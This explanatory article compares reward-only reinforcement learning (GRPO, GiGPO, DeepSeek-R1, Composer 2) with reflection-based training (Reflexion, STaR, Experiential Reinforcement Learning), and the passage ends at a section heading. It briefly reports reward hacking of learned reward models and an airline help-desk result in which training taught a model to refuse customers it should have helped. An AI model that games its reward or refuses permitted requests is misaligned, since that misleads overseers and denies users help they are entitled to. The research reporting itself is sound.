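# Reflection-based learning in agents compared with reward-only reinforcement learning

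## Learning from rewards and learning from written reflection

Reflection-based learning is a family of methods for training language-model agents, which are language models that act in an environment, such as a game or a code interpreter, by writing text. After attempting a task, the model writes down what went wrong and what to do differently, and a training procedure uses that text to change the model's weights. In the more common approach, reward-only reinforcement learning, a program scores each attempt, usually as a pass or a fail, and that score is the only information about the outcome used to change the weights. Reward-only training has a strong record in mathematics and coding, so it is the baseline for judging reflection-based methods, most of which date from 2026.

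### A game without rules

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on a version of the game Frozen Lake that is small enough to keep in one's head. Each board is a grid of letters, for example:

```
A D D
D C D
D D B
```

On each board, A marks the agent, B the goal, C a hole and D safe ice. The model sees the letters but isn't told what they mean. It can answer Up, Down, Left or Right, and it has eight moves. Boards range from 2×2 to 9×9 and the layout keeps changing, but the letters keep their meaning, so what the model learns about them on one board can carry over to the next.

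The model's policy, $\pi_\theta$, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training changes the model's weights, $\theta$. An attempt, also called a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete run through the game, including the reasoning the model writes before each move. The reward is 1 if the agent reaches B and 0 otherwise. The environment also prints feedback, such as "The agent fell into the hole".

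A person would avoid C after reading that message once, but a model trained only on rewards has to learn about C less directly.

### From ten scores to an update

The usual reward-only algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It starts by having the model make several attempts at the same task, say $G$ of them. A program scores each one, which gives the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt, a measure of how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

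$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of the scores from their mean. The update raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the update small, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value based on one batch, and a penalty pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference model.

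PPO, an older algorithm, estimates the expected score with a second network about the same size as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory. But it needs many more attempts per task, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, because it can judge an attempt only by comparing it with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question, while Shi and colleagues used ten for their reward-only baseline.

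Say the model plays the board above ten times and reaches the goal twice. The mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.4$. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, and each failure gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. The same sum for other groups of ten:

| Successes | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
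| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +3 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |

Rarer successes produce larger updates as a by-product of dividing by the standard deviation, and some later implementations leave the division out. The baseline in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) omits it, which would change +2 and −0.5 to +0.8 and −0.2.

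In the bottom row, all ten attempts fell into the hole. Every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero). The penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies, but it is unrelated to the task, so the model learns nothing about the task from these failures. A group of ten successes also yields zero advantages, but then there is little left to learn.

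All-failed groups are common on hard tasks. A model that solves a board 5% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. At a success rate of 1%, the figure is about 90%, and even 64 attempts will all fail slightly more than half the time. (The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is called pass@k.) Ding (2026), in *HDPO*, uses the term "cliff" for such tasks and points out that the model can make progress on them only indirectly, through what it learns on other tasks. This works reasonably well in Frozen Lake, where the model can learn the meaning of C as well on a tiny board as on a large one, but it isn't possible in a family of tasks with no easy members.

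### The same credit for every token

GRPO computes one advantage per attempt and applies it to all of the attempt's tokens. Suppose an attempt on the board above fails by going Right and then Down, into the hole. Right was a good opening move, but it gets an advantage of −0.5, as does every word of reasoning that led to it. If a successful attempt begins with Up, bumps into the edge of the board, and then goes Right, Right, Down, Down, the useless Up gets an advantage of +2.

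Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps of an attempt caused its success or failure, and GRPO solves it statistically. Over many groups, opening with Right appears in most of the winning attempts and only some of the losing ones, while Down from the middle of the top row appears only in losing ones, so the combined updates favor the first move and discourage the second. This works quickly with four moves, but the noise is much worse with four hundred. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a second model scores each step of the reasoning, but that model must itself be trained, and its scores may not match what actually leads to success.

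### What a pass or a fail leaves out

*STRIDE* (2026) puts the complaint about scores into the language of information theory. Let $R$ be the reward and $Z$ the guidance that an ideal tutor would give about the reasoning. Then

$$I(R;Z) \le H(R) \le 1 \text{ bit}$$

The information that the reward carries about $Z$ cannot exceed the reward's own entropy $H(R)$, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no reward. The entropy reaches one bit only when success and failure are equally likely. It is 0.72 bits at a success rate of 20%, about 0.08 at 1%, and zero at zero. Longer attempts do not raise the one-bit limit. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "21" to a sum and finds out that 21 is wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or made an arithmetic mistake. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for training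 language models, uses the estimate of one bit per episode to explain why a small set of added weights is enough for reinforcement learning, since there is so little to store.

An error message contains more information than a score. Hübotter and colleagues show one from their coding environment that reports a division by zero, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. Very different bugs would all have scored 0 but produced different messages.

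It is therefore somewhat surprising that reward-only training works at all. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) treats this as a puzzle, because one bit is very little information for an attempt of a hundred thousand tokens. Part of the answer must be that the bound limits how much information the model receives, not how useful that information is. A model that sometimes treats C as a prize and sometimes as a danger already has both strategies, so a few bits will settle which one to keep. Reward-only training runs into difficulty when the model hardly ever produces the right behaviour.

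Some text feedback also carries few bits. The messages in Frozen Lake come from a short list of fixed strings, so by the same arithmetic each carries about two bits. They are still useful because each arrives right after the move that caused it, and a pretrained language model can already interpret a message about falling into a hole. Reward-only training wastes that message, because the game ends at that moment and the model never writes another token that could depend on it. The case for reflection therefore depends less on how many bits the text carries than on whether the model can interpret its own failure correctly. A model that misinterprets its failure gains nothing from the extra text and may well end up worse off.

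### Moving behaviour into the weights

Suppose the model has read the message and written itself a note that C is deadly, and that it now plays well with the note in its prompt. Getting that behaviour into the weights requires further training. The standard method is distillation, which trains a student model to behave like a teacher.

The simplest form of training is to have the model imitate chosen outputs. These are attempts that came from a teacher or passed a filter, and supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in them. This is off-policy training, because the text does not come from the current model under its normal prompt. Lu describes its drawback, compounding error. If a teacher moving through a grid always walks Right, Right, Down, Down, it never shows the student what to do from the bottom left corner. A student that strays there has no example to follow and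 may make further mistakes.

In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempt instead. The teacher computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's text, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Lu compares this to having a chess coach grade each of the learner's moves, and reward-only training to being told only who won. The student gets feedback on every token, in situations it actually encounters, but the method requires access to the teacher's token probabilities.

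"Towards them" needs a measure of distance, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

The KL divergence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. The order of the distributions matters. Forward KL, $\text{KL}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, penalises the student for giving little probability to tokens the teacher might produce, while reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{teacher})$, penalises it for producing tokens the teacher would avoid.

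The first move on the board above shows the difference. Right and Down both start a shortest route, while Up and Left bump into the edge. Let the teacher give 49% each to Right and Down and 1% each to Up and Left, and compare two students (with natural logarithms):

| Student's first move | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Right 97%, the other three 1% each | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| All four 25% each | 0.60 | 1.27 |

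Forward KL ranks the student that wastes half of its opening moves above the one that has lost a good route, and reverse KL ranks them the other way around. The student that has lost a route seems better for an agent that has to act, and on-policy distillation commonly uses reverse KL. But losing routes hurts when a model gets several tries at a hard problem, so Ding prefers the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise that measures how far the teacher and student each are from their average.

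Context distillation changes who the teacher is. Teacher and student are the same model, and the teacher simply has some extra text $c$ in its prompt. In the on-policy version, which *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) sets out, the student answers task $x$ without $c$, producing the tokens $y$, and training minimises

$$\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

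where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. (The method also allows a separate, larger teacher.) If $c$ is the sentence "C is a hole that ends the game", the student should end up avoiding C without the sentence. Researchers call this internalising the text.

The technique is older than its use with reflections. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it as a way to remove a long, fixed prompt, which takes up room in the model's limited context window and uses computation every time. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied it to reasoning. They had a model solve tasks using instructions and a scratchpad, then fine-tuned it to give the same final answers from the task alone. Among other things, the model learned to do eight-digit addition without writing out the steps.

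Text that is available in training but not at deployment is called privileged information. A model that reads this text and then guides a copy of itself that hasn't, the student, is called a self-teacher. A self-teacher need not write anything. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), it scores each of the student's tokens. The difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to a token shows how the extra text changes the assessment of that token. This directly addresses the credit assignment problem, provided that the teacher's assessments are good.

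*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) considers the transfer successful if the model behaves as if $c$ were still in its prompt. Current methods do less well by a related standard, which is that the model's answers should stay the same whether or not $c$ is in the prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that putting the original text back in the trained student's prompt lowers its accuracy in most of the settings tested, and can make answers wrong that were right without it.

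### Learning from failure before 2026

The idea that an agent can learn from a failed attempt predates language-model agents. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robot arms that got a signal only on success. They give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The standard conclusion is that the shot failed, but it is equally true that the shot would have succeeded if the net had been further to the right. Their algorithm therefore stores each attempt a second time, with a goal that the attempt did reach, and trains on both copies. In a toy problem where the agent flips one bit at a time to make a string match a target, the learner solved strings of up to 13 bits without this relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

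In Frozen Lake, the equivalent would be to record an attempt that ended in the bottom left corner as a correct demonstration of how to get there. This requires interchangeable goals and a program that can tell which one the agent reached. Code that crashes is seldom a correct solution to another useful problem.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied hindsight to language models. Its procedure has the model write out its reasoning for each question in a dataset, fine-tunes it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. This loop alone stalls because questions the model gets wrong contribute nothing to training, as happens in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. For those questions, the procedure therefore gives the model the correct answer as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before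 checking out, and the hint is "grocery cart". The procedure deletes the hint from the prompt before training, as if the model had reasoned unaided, which is in effect context distillation. Trained this way, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. However, the filter checks only the final answer, so the model can also be trained on bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

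Unlike STaR, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) has the model explain what it did wrong. The system has three parts, each a language model or a simple program. An actor makes an attempt, an evaluator scores it, and a self-reflection model reads the attempt and the score and writes a short diagnosis. The diagnosis goes into a memory that holds one to three such notes, which the actor reads before its next attempt. The weights stay frozen throughout.

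In one run of ALFWorld, a text-based household game, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk, tried to use a lamp that was not there and failed. It then wrote a reflection noting that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first, and on the next trial it succeeded in three actions. Over twelve rounds, the agent solved 130 of 134 household tasks. An agent that could retry tasks but wrote no reflections stopped improving after six or seven rounds.

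In control experiments on questions that require combining several documents, written reflections raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than showing the model its previous attempt, so the diagnosis adds something that the record of the attempt lacks. On fifty hard programming problems in the language Rust, the base model solved 60%. Reflection together with self-written tests raised that to 68%, tests without reflection left it at 60%, and reflection without tests lowered it to 52%, apparently because the model kept changing programs that already worked. Reflection needs some outside evidence of failure. It also needs a capable model. The weaker model starchat-beta scored 26% on a Python benchmark both with and without reflection. On a simulated shopping site, where success depends on trying very different searches, Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds because neither the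 scores nor the reflections were improving.

Reflexion's limits follow from its frozen weights. A lesson works only while it takes up space in the prompt, which has room for at most three, so a fourth replaces the first. Many lessons, such as the lamp being on desk 1, are also useful only in one room, and in the next the agent starts again as the same model. An agent that gets only one try at a task gains nothing, since it has no earlier failure to reflect on. *Re-ReST* (2024) took an early step past these limits by training a separate reflector to improve an agent's outputs, then fine-tuning the agent on the improved outputs alongside its own.

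### Four choices

Later methods differ first of all in what the model reads before it reflects. This may be a score alone, a message from the environment or, as in STaR, the correct answer. More informative feedback makes it easier to diagnose what went wrong, but it is less often available.

Some methods also have the model try again after reflecting. This requires an extra attempt, but it tests the reflection against the environment, whereas a method without a retry has to assume the reflection is correct.

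The designer must also choose whether to train on the improved attempt, the original failed attempt with a self-teacher's probabilities attached to each token, or the reflection itself.

An agent has to keep what it learned when it is deployed. Experiential Reinforcement Learning, which Shi and colleagues tested on Frozen Lake, keeps only the changed weights, so the deployed agent needs no notes or second try. Other methods keep the notes, which take up space in the prompt but can be read, corrected or deleted by a person.

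## Reward-only training of agents: what it achieves and where it stalls

A designer who trains on rewards alone can skip all four of these choices, and that simplicity is a large part of the method's appeal. Training maximises the expected reward. With pass-or-fail scoring, this is the success rate, which is what matters once the agent is in use. Training doesn't use explanations of failures, so a mistaken explanation can't affect it.

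Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, derived where this objective pulls the model. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty, a GRPO update moves the probability of an action $a$ after a history $h$ towards

$$q(a \mid h) \propto \pi(a \mid h)\,\Pr(\text{success} \mid h, a)$$

which is how often the action occurs among the successful attempts that pass through $h$. Suppose an agent opens a Frozen Lake board with Right half the time and wins 40% of those games, and opens with Up the other half and wins 10%. Then 80% of its wins begin with Right, so training pulls the probability of Right from 50% towards 80%. The next round starts from the new policy and pulls further. Nobody, including the model, has to know why Right works.

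The same derivation also implies that making failures less likely pushes the model, on average, in the same direction as making successes more likely. Failed attempts therefore teach the model nothing that successful ones don't.

### DeepSeek-R1

The founding result for language models is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model with GRPO on mathematics, coding and logic problems without first showing it worked solutions. A program checked each final answer or ran the code against tests, and a second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between tags. The run took 10,400 training steps and used about 5.3 million attempts, 16 per question. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, the model's success rate rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

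DeepSeek's researchers argued that human-written solutions limit a model to the level of its examples and may keep it from finding better ways of reasoning. They also avoided learned reward models, which they had found vulnerable to reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring). During training, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although the reward didn't specifically target checking. Reward-only training can therefore produce a kind of reflection, but this reflection happens before the model receives its score, so it can't use feedback the environment gives at the end of a failed attempt.

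The resulting model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the main release, DeepSeek added example conversations and a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Other groups extended the method to agents. *PBSD* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Search-R1, which trained models to search while they reason, and DeepResearcher, which moved this training to the live web.

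### Results on agent tasks

Yu and colleagues trained open Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in several environments, four of which recur throughout this literature:

- **ALFWorld** is the text-based household game from the Reflexion experiments.
- **WebShop** is a simulated shopping site with over 1.1 million products, where the agent must buy one that fits a written request.
- **ScienceWorld** asks the agent to carry out elementary science experiments in a simulated world.
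- **AppWorld** asks it to write code that operates consumer apps, with a normal and a harder "challenge" set of tasks.

The table gives success rates in percent for a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld and a 7-billion-parameter model on the other tasks. The last column shows results for GPT-5.5, a much stronger OpenAI model, without training on these tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | With Reflexion | After GRPO | GPT-5.5 |
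|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 34.0 | 54.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 |
| WebShop | 2.5 | 4.0 | 64.5 | 56.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 2.5 | 6.0 | 64.5 | 79.0 |
| AppWorld, normal | 1.2 | – | 41.7 | – |
| AppWorld, challenge | 0.7 | – | 18.7 | – |

Training with GRPO raised a small model from almost no successes on WebShop to a higher score than GPT-5.5's. Reflexion, which does not update the weights, improved the same model only slightly outside ALFWorld.

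GRPO scores vary considerably between papers, even for the same 7-billion-parameter model. On ALFWorld, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) reported 77.6% in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) quote 83.3% from another paper in *RELACE*, and Yu and colleagues got 90.5%. The corresponding WebShop scores are 66.1%, 75.0% and 64.5%, which rank the papers differently. A new method that beats GRPO by ten points on ALFWorld may therefore only have beaten a weak GRPO run.

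### Composer 2

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reward training on a far larger model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters. It continued the model's pretraining on code, then applied reinforcement learning in close copies of the environment its customers use. The algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, and further rewards and penalties apply to habits such as leaving to-do items unfinished.

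On CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3% for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. These gains include the effect of the extra pretraining. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual depends on who tested the base model. Composer 2 scored 73.7%, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's setup and 73.0% according to its maker.

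Cursor left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it can magnify trivial differences in reward. Suppose all ten attempts at a task are correct, but five score 1.00 and five score 0.99 because they are slightly longer. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it gives advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if half the attempts had failed. Without the division, the advantages are +0.005 and −0.005.

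Composer 2 also learns to summarise its progress when an attempt outgrows the context window, and then continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summary's tokens too, so training favours summaries that lead to success and discourages those that lose critical information, without anyone having to judge the summaries themselves.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, and several methods address this problem. Feng and colleagues proposed one of them, Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO). Attempts at the same task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results, so GiGPO collects every action taken from that state and compares what followed.

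Each action gets a discounted return, which is the sum of later rewards, shrunk by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

The step advantage $A^S$ is this return minus the average return of all actions from the same state, optionally divided by their standard deviation. The algorithm adds it to the usual advantage for the whole attempt, $A^E$:

$$A = A^E + \omega A^S$$

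Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 and illustrate the idea with two attempts on WebShop. In one, the agent clicks the second item on a results page, which is the wrong item, then goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the other, it clicks Next Page on the same results page and never finds the item. The calculation here uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and omits the division by the standard deviation. The purchase earns 1, so the click on the first item, one step earlier, has a return of 0.9, and the click on the second item, three steps earlier, has a return of $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The click on Next Page has a return of 0, so the average of the three returns is 0.54.

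| Click on the results page | Return | $A^S$ | $A^E$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First item (right) | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.50 | +0.86 |
| Second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Next Page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −1.04 |

GRPO would give both item clicks +0.50. GiGPO ranks them correctly, but here it gives the wrong click even more credit than GRPO does, because that click still did better than Next Page. If enough attempts went straight to the first item, the average would rise above 0.73 and the wrong click's step advantage would turn negative.

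With the 7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success from 77.6% to 90.2% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. It needs no extra attempts, and the additional arithmetic took about half a second in a six-minute training iteration. But it depends on states recurring. On AppWorld, GiGPO scored only slightly higher than GRPO (25.7% against 24.8%), according to results that Yu and colleagues quote from another paper, probably because an agent that writes code rarely reaches exactly the same state twice.

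*STAPO* (2026) addresses this by also grouping similar states when the observations are free text. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) raises the opposite objection, that agents in identical states can have made different progress. An agent at the desk holding the mug is further along than one still looking for it, even if both read the same description of the desk. Looser matching gives more comparisons but makes this problem worse.

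### Tasks without successes

None of this helps when every attempt fails. With a pass-or-fail reward, every return in an all-failed group is zero, so GiGPO's step advantages are also zero. RELACE, Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method, goes slightly beyond reward-only training. It reweights each action's return by how much more plausible the action looks once the model has seen the final observation, but returns of zero remain zero after reweighting. Learning from tasks with no success in 64 attempts requires another signal, such as the written explanations that Retrospection-Only Fine-Tuning uses.

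Training on successes can also mislead a model when some tasks are much easier than others. Yu and colleagues added a second objective to GRPO, training the model to predict its own next few actions in successful attempts. This raised the normal AppWorld score from 41.7% to 55.4% but lowered success on a simulated airline help desk from 26.2% to 16.2%. In 38% of the airline tasks, the model should leave the booking database unchanged, typically by refusing the request. Early in training, it succeeded on 52% of these tasks but only 8.9% of those that required a change. Most of its successes were therefore refusals, and it learned to refuse customers it should have helped.

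A single final score is even less informative when attempts are long. Tian and colleagues trained a search agent with 30 billion parameters and tested it on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. GRPO raised its overall score only from 29.8% to 32.3%, and its score on the hardest questions from 1.5% to 2.25%. The training set had just 575 questions, and the model could already answer about a third of similar ones. So the result mostly shows that training on easier questions transferred poorly to the hardest ones. A larger, harder training set might have worked better.

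Cursor, whose Composer 2 is among the best evidence for reward training, ran into the same limit. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Cursor also kept the reward for the whole attempt.

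### Training collapse

Reward-only training can also undo its own progress. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks, including Frozen Lake and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. On the simpler tasks, performance often improved for a while and then collapsed. In a betting game, the model at first weighed the options in different ways but later repeated the same phrases. *RAGEN* calls this the Echo Trap, in which training reinforces whatever wording happened to precede a reward until the model produces little else.

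Some warning signs appear before the collapse. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of scores within groups fell sharply at step 40, while the average score held up until about step 90. Once the size of the updates spiked, recovery was unlikely. Training on only the 75% of tasks with the most varied scores delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping only the top half prevented it. GRPO benefited less from this filtering.

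The model's reasoning also shrank. In Sokoban it fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps, and a model trained without any reasoning did about as well (20.7% against 21.5%). R1-Zero's reasoning, by contrast, grew under a similar kind of reward. This is probably because long reasoning helped R1-Zero get the right answer, whereas trial and error often worked in these small games, so the reward did little to encourage reasoning.

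In a follow-up, *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) connect the problem to groups whose attempts all score alike. They sorted tasks by how much their scores varied and measured what drove the updates. The part that came from the task grew with the variation, while the part that came from regularisation (the penalty for drifting from the reference model and a bonus for varied output) stayed the same. All-failed groups are therefore harmful, because their updates come from regularisation, which over time turns the reasoning into templates that look varied but would fit any problem.

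To detect generic reasoning, the researchers check which of 64 problems a piece of the model's reasoning fits best. If the reasoning has become generic, the match is no better than chance, or 1 in 64. A related measure correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the usual measure, the variety of answers to a single problem, had a slightly negative correlation. Discarding the tasks with the least varied scores made the reasoning less generic and improved results, but it also discarded groups in which every attempt failed, along with whatever the model might have learned from them.

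These collapses are a risk but not inevitable. The original experiments on the simple games used 0.5-billion-parameter models, while a 3-billion-parameter model improved on WebShop without collapsing, and Composer 2 improved steadily throughout its training.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers disagree about whether reward-only training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for a task that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt.

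Training can make a model more reliable while reducing the range of tasks it can solve. For example, a model that solves one task 30% of the time and another 5% of the time has an average success rate of 17.5%, but its pass@64, the chance of solving a task at least once in 64 attempts, averages about 98%. If training makes it always solve the first task and never the second, its average success rate rises to 50% while its pass@64 falls to 50%.

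This could happen because the formula that Yu and colleagues derived multiplies each action's current probability by its chance of success, so an action the model never tries stays at zero however good it is. Feng and colleagues observed similar narrowing on ALFWorld. Late in training, a typical state was visited six to eight times across a group of eight attempts, which suggests that the attempts followed much the same path. An agent that has narrowed in this way succeeds often but gains little from trying again.

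However, a language model almost never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, rare successes can become more common over many rounds, and what a model learns on one task can change what it tries on another. The Composer 2 report acknowledges the growing literature on the view that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates a model on solutions it already knows, and presents its own results in response. On tasks held out from training, both the average score and the best score out of several attempts rose throughout reinforcement learning. Because the comparison covers only that stage, the extra pretraining can't explain the rise.

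This is good evidence against a necessary trade-off between reliability and range, at least in a large run with varied tasks, but it doesn't show that the solutions were new. If the chance of solving a task rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, pass@16 rises from about 2% to 56%, even though the original model could already have found the solution with enough attempts. Checking whether the solutions were new would require sampling the original model thousands of times on each newly solved task. The distinction hardly matters to someone who will run the agent only a few times, except on tasks the original model would fail however often it tried.

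## Experiential Reinforcement Learning: attempt, reflect, retry, internalise

Shi and colleagues at the University of Southern California and Microsoft published Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) in February 2026. The method is meant to produce more successful attempts for training to reinforce. After a failed attempt, the model writes itself new instructions and tries the same task again. If the retry succeeds, further training teaches the model to repeat the successful behaviour without the instructions.

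### Rewarding only the reflection

The closest precursor, *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025), trained only the reflection step of this loop. It gave a model one of its own wrong answers and asked it to explain briefly what had gone wrong. The model then answered again with the explanation in its prompt. If the new answer was correct, GRPO raised the probability of the explanation's tokens. All other tokens, including those of the correct answer, got an advantage of zero, because the aim was to make the model better at reflecting in general rather than at one particular task.

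The experiments tested this on two tasks. In function calling, the model picks a software tool from a list and fills in its settings. In Countdown, it combines three or four given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the tested Qwen models, which reflected before any second try.

| Task and model size | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
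|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, 1.5 billion | 32.6 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| Function calling, 7 billion | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Function calling, 72 billion | 73.7 | 76.6 | – | – |
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 6.0 | 10.2 | 34.9 | 45.0 |
| Countdown, 7 billion | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |
| Countdown, 72 billion | 45.2 | 49.9 | – | – |

Training improved first answers as well as second ones, although first answers never earned a reward. Bensal and colleagues suggest that practice at reflecting improves reasoning in general. Another, simpler explanation for Countdown is that the model can work out the sum inside its reflection, which makes rewarding the reflection much like rewarding the answer. A comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same problems would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the results tables compare the trained models only with untrained ones.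 The method also needs a model that can reflect. Models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters answered and reflected so badly that the researchers left them out.

The best scores in the table still depend on a second attempt, so the deployed model must receive feedback when its first answer is wrong. Experiential Reinforcement Learning (ERL) trains the first attempt, the reflection and the second attempt together, and adds a step meant to make the first attempt as good as the second.

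### One training step

For each attempt at a task $x$, ERL goes through these steps:

1. **First attempt.** The model produces $y^{(1)}$ from its normal prompt. The environment returns a reward $r^{(1)}$ and some text feedback $f^{(1)}$, and GRPO updates the weights as in reward-only training.
2. **Gate.** If the reward is 1, the process stops here. It continues only if $r^{(1)} < \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ is 1.
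3. **Reflection.** The model reads the task, its attempt, the feedback, the reward and a stored reflection $m$ from earlier in training. It then writes a new reflection, $\Delta$.
4. **Retry.** The model attempts the same task again with $\Delta$ in its prompt, producing $y^{(2)}$ and earning $r^{(2)}$.
5. **Credit.** The reflection gets the retry's reward as its own, and GRPO updates the weights on both the reflection and the retry.
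6. **Memory.** If $r^{(2)} > \tau$, the new reflection replaces the stored one.
7. **Internalisation.** If the retry earned any reward, the model learns to produce $y^{(2)}$ from $x$ alone.

The reflection is a complete new system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's context. In the grid games, the model has to write a rulebook covering what the symbols mean, what the actions do, the objective and a strategy. The request for this rulebook describes a large collection of winning and losing attempts, but the algorithm supplies only one failed attempt and the stored reflection. The retry's prompt contains the reflection but not the failed attempt, so the rulebook has to include anything the model learned from its failure.

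Two losses do the training. The first covers steps 1 and 5:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[A \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \cdot)\big]$$

Here $y$ is a first attempt, a reflection or a retry, $A$ is its advantage, and the dot stands for whatever else was in the prompt. Internalisation has its own loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(r^{(2)} > 0)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^{(2)} \mid x)\big]$$

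The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the retry earned a reward and 0 otherwise, so the model imitates only rewarded retries. A successful retry enters training twice, once with the reflection in the prompt and once without it. The second use is the off-policy form of context distillation. Shi and colleagues found that off-policy data can make training unstable, so they apply clipping and the other usual safeguards here too. They mention token-level distillation on the model's own unguided attempts as an alternative.

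The memory rule can't work as printed. It requires a retry to earn a reward above 1, which is the maximum, so the memory stays empty. The intended condition is probably a reward of at least 1.

### Four failures and two successful retries

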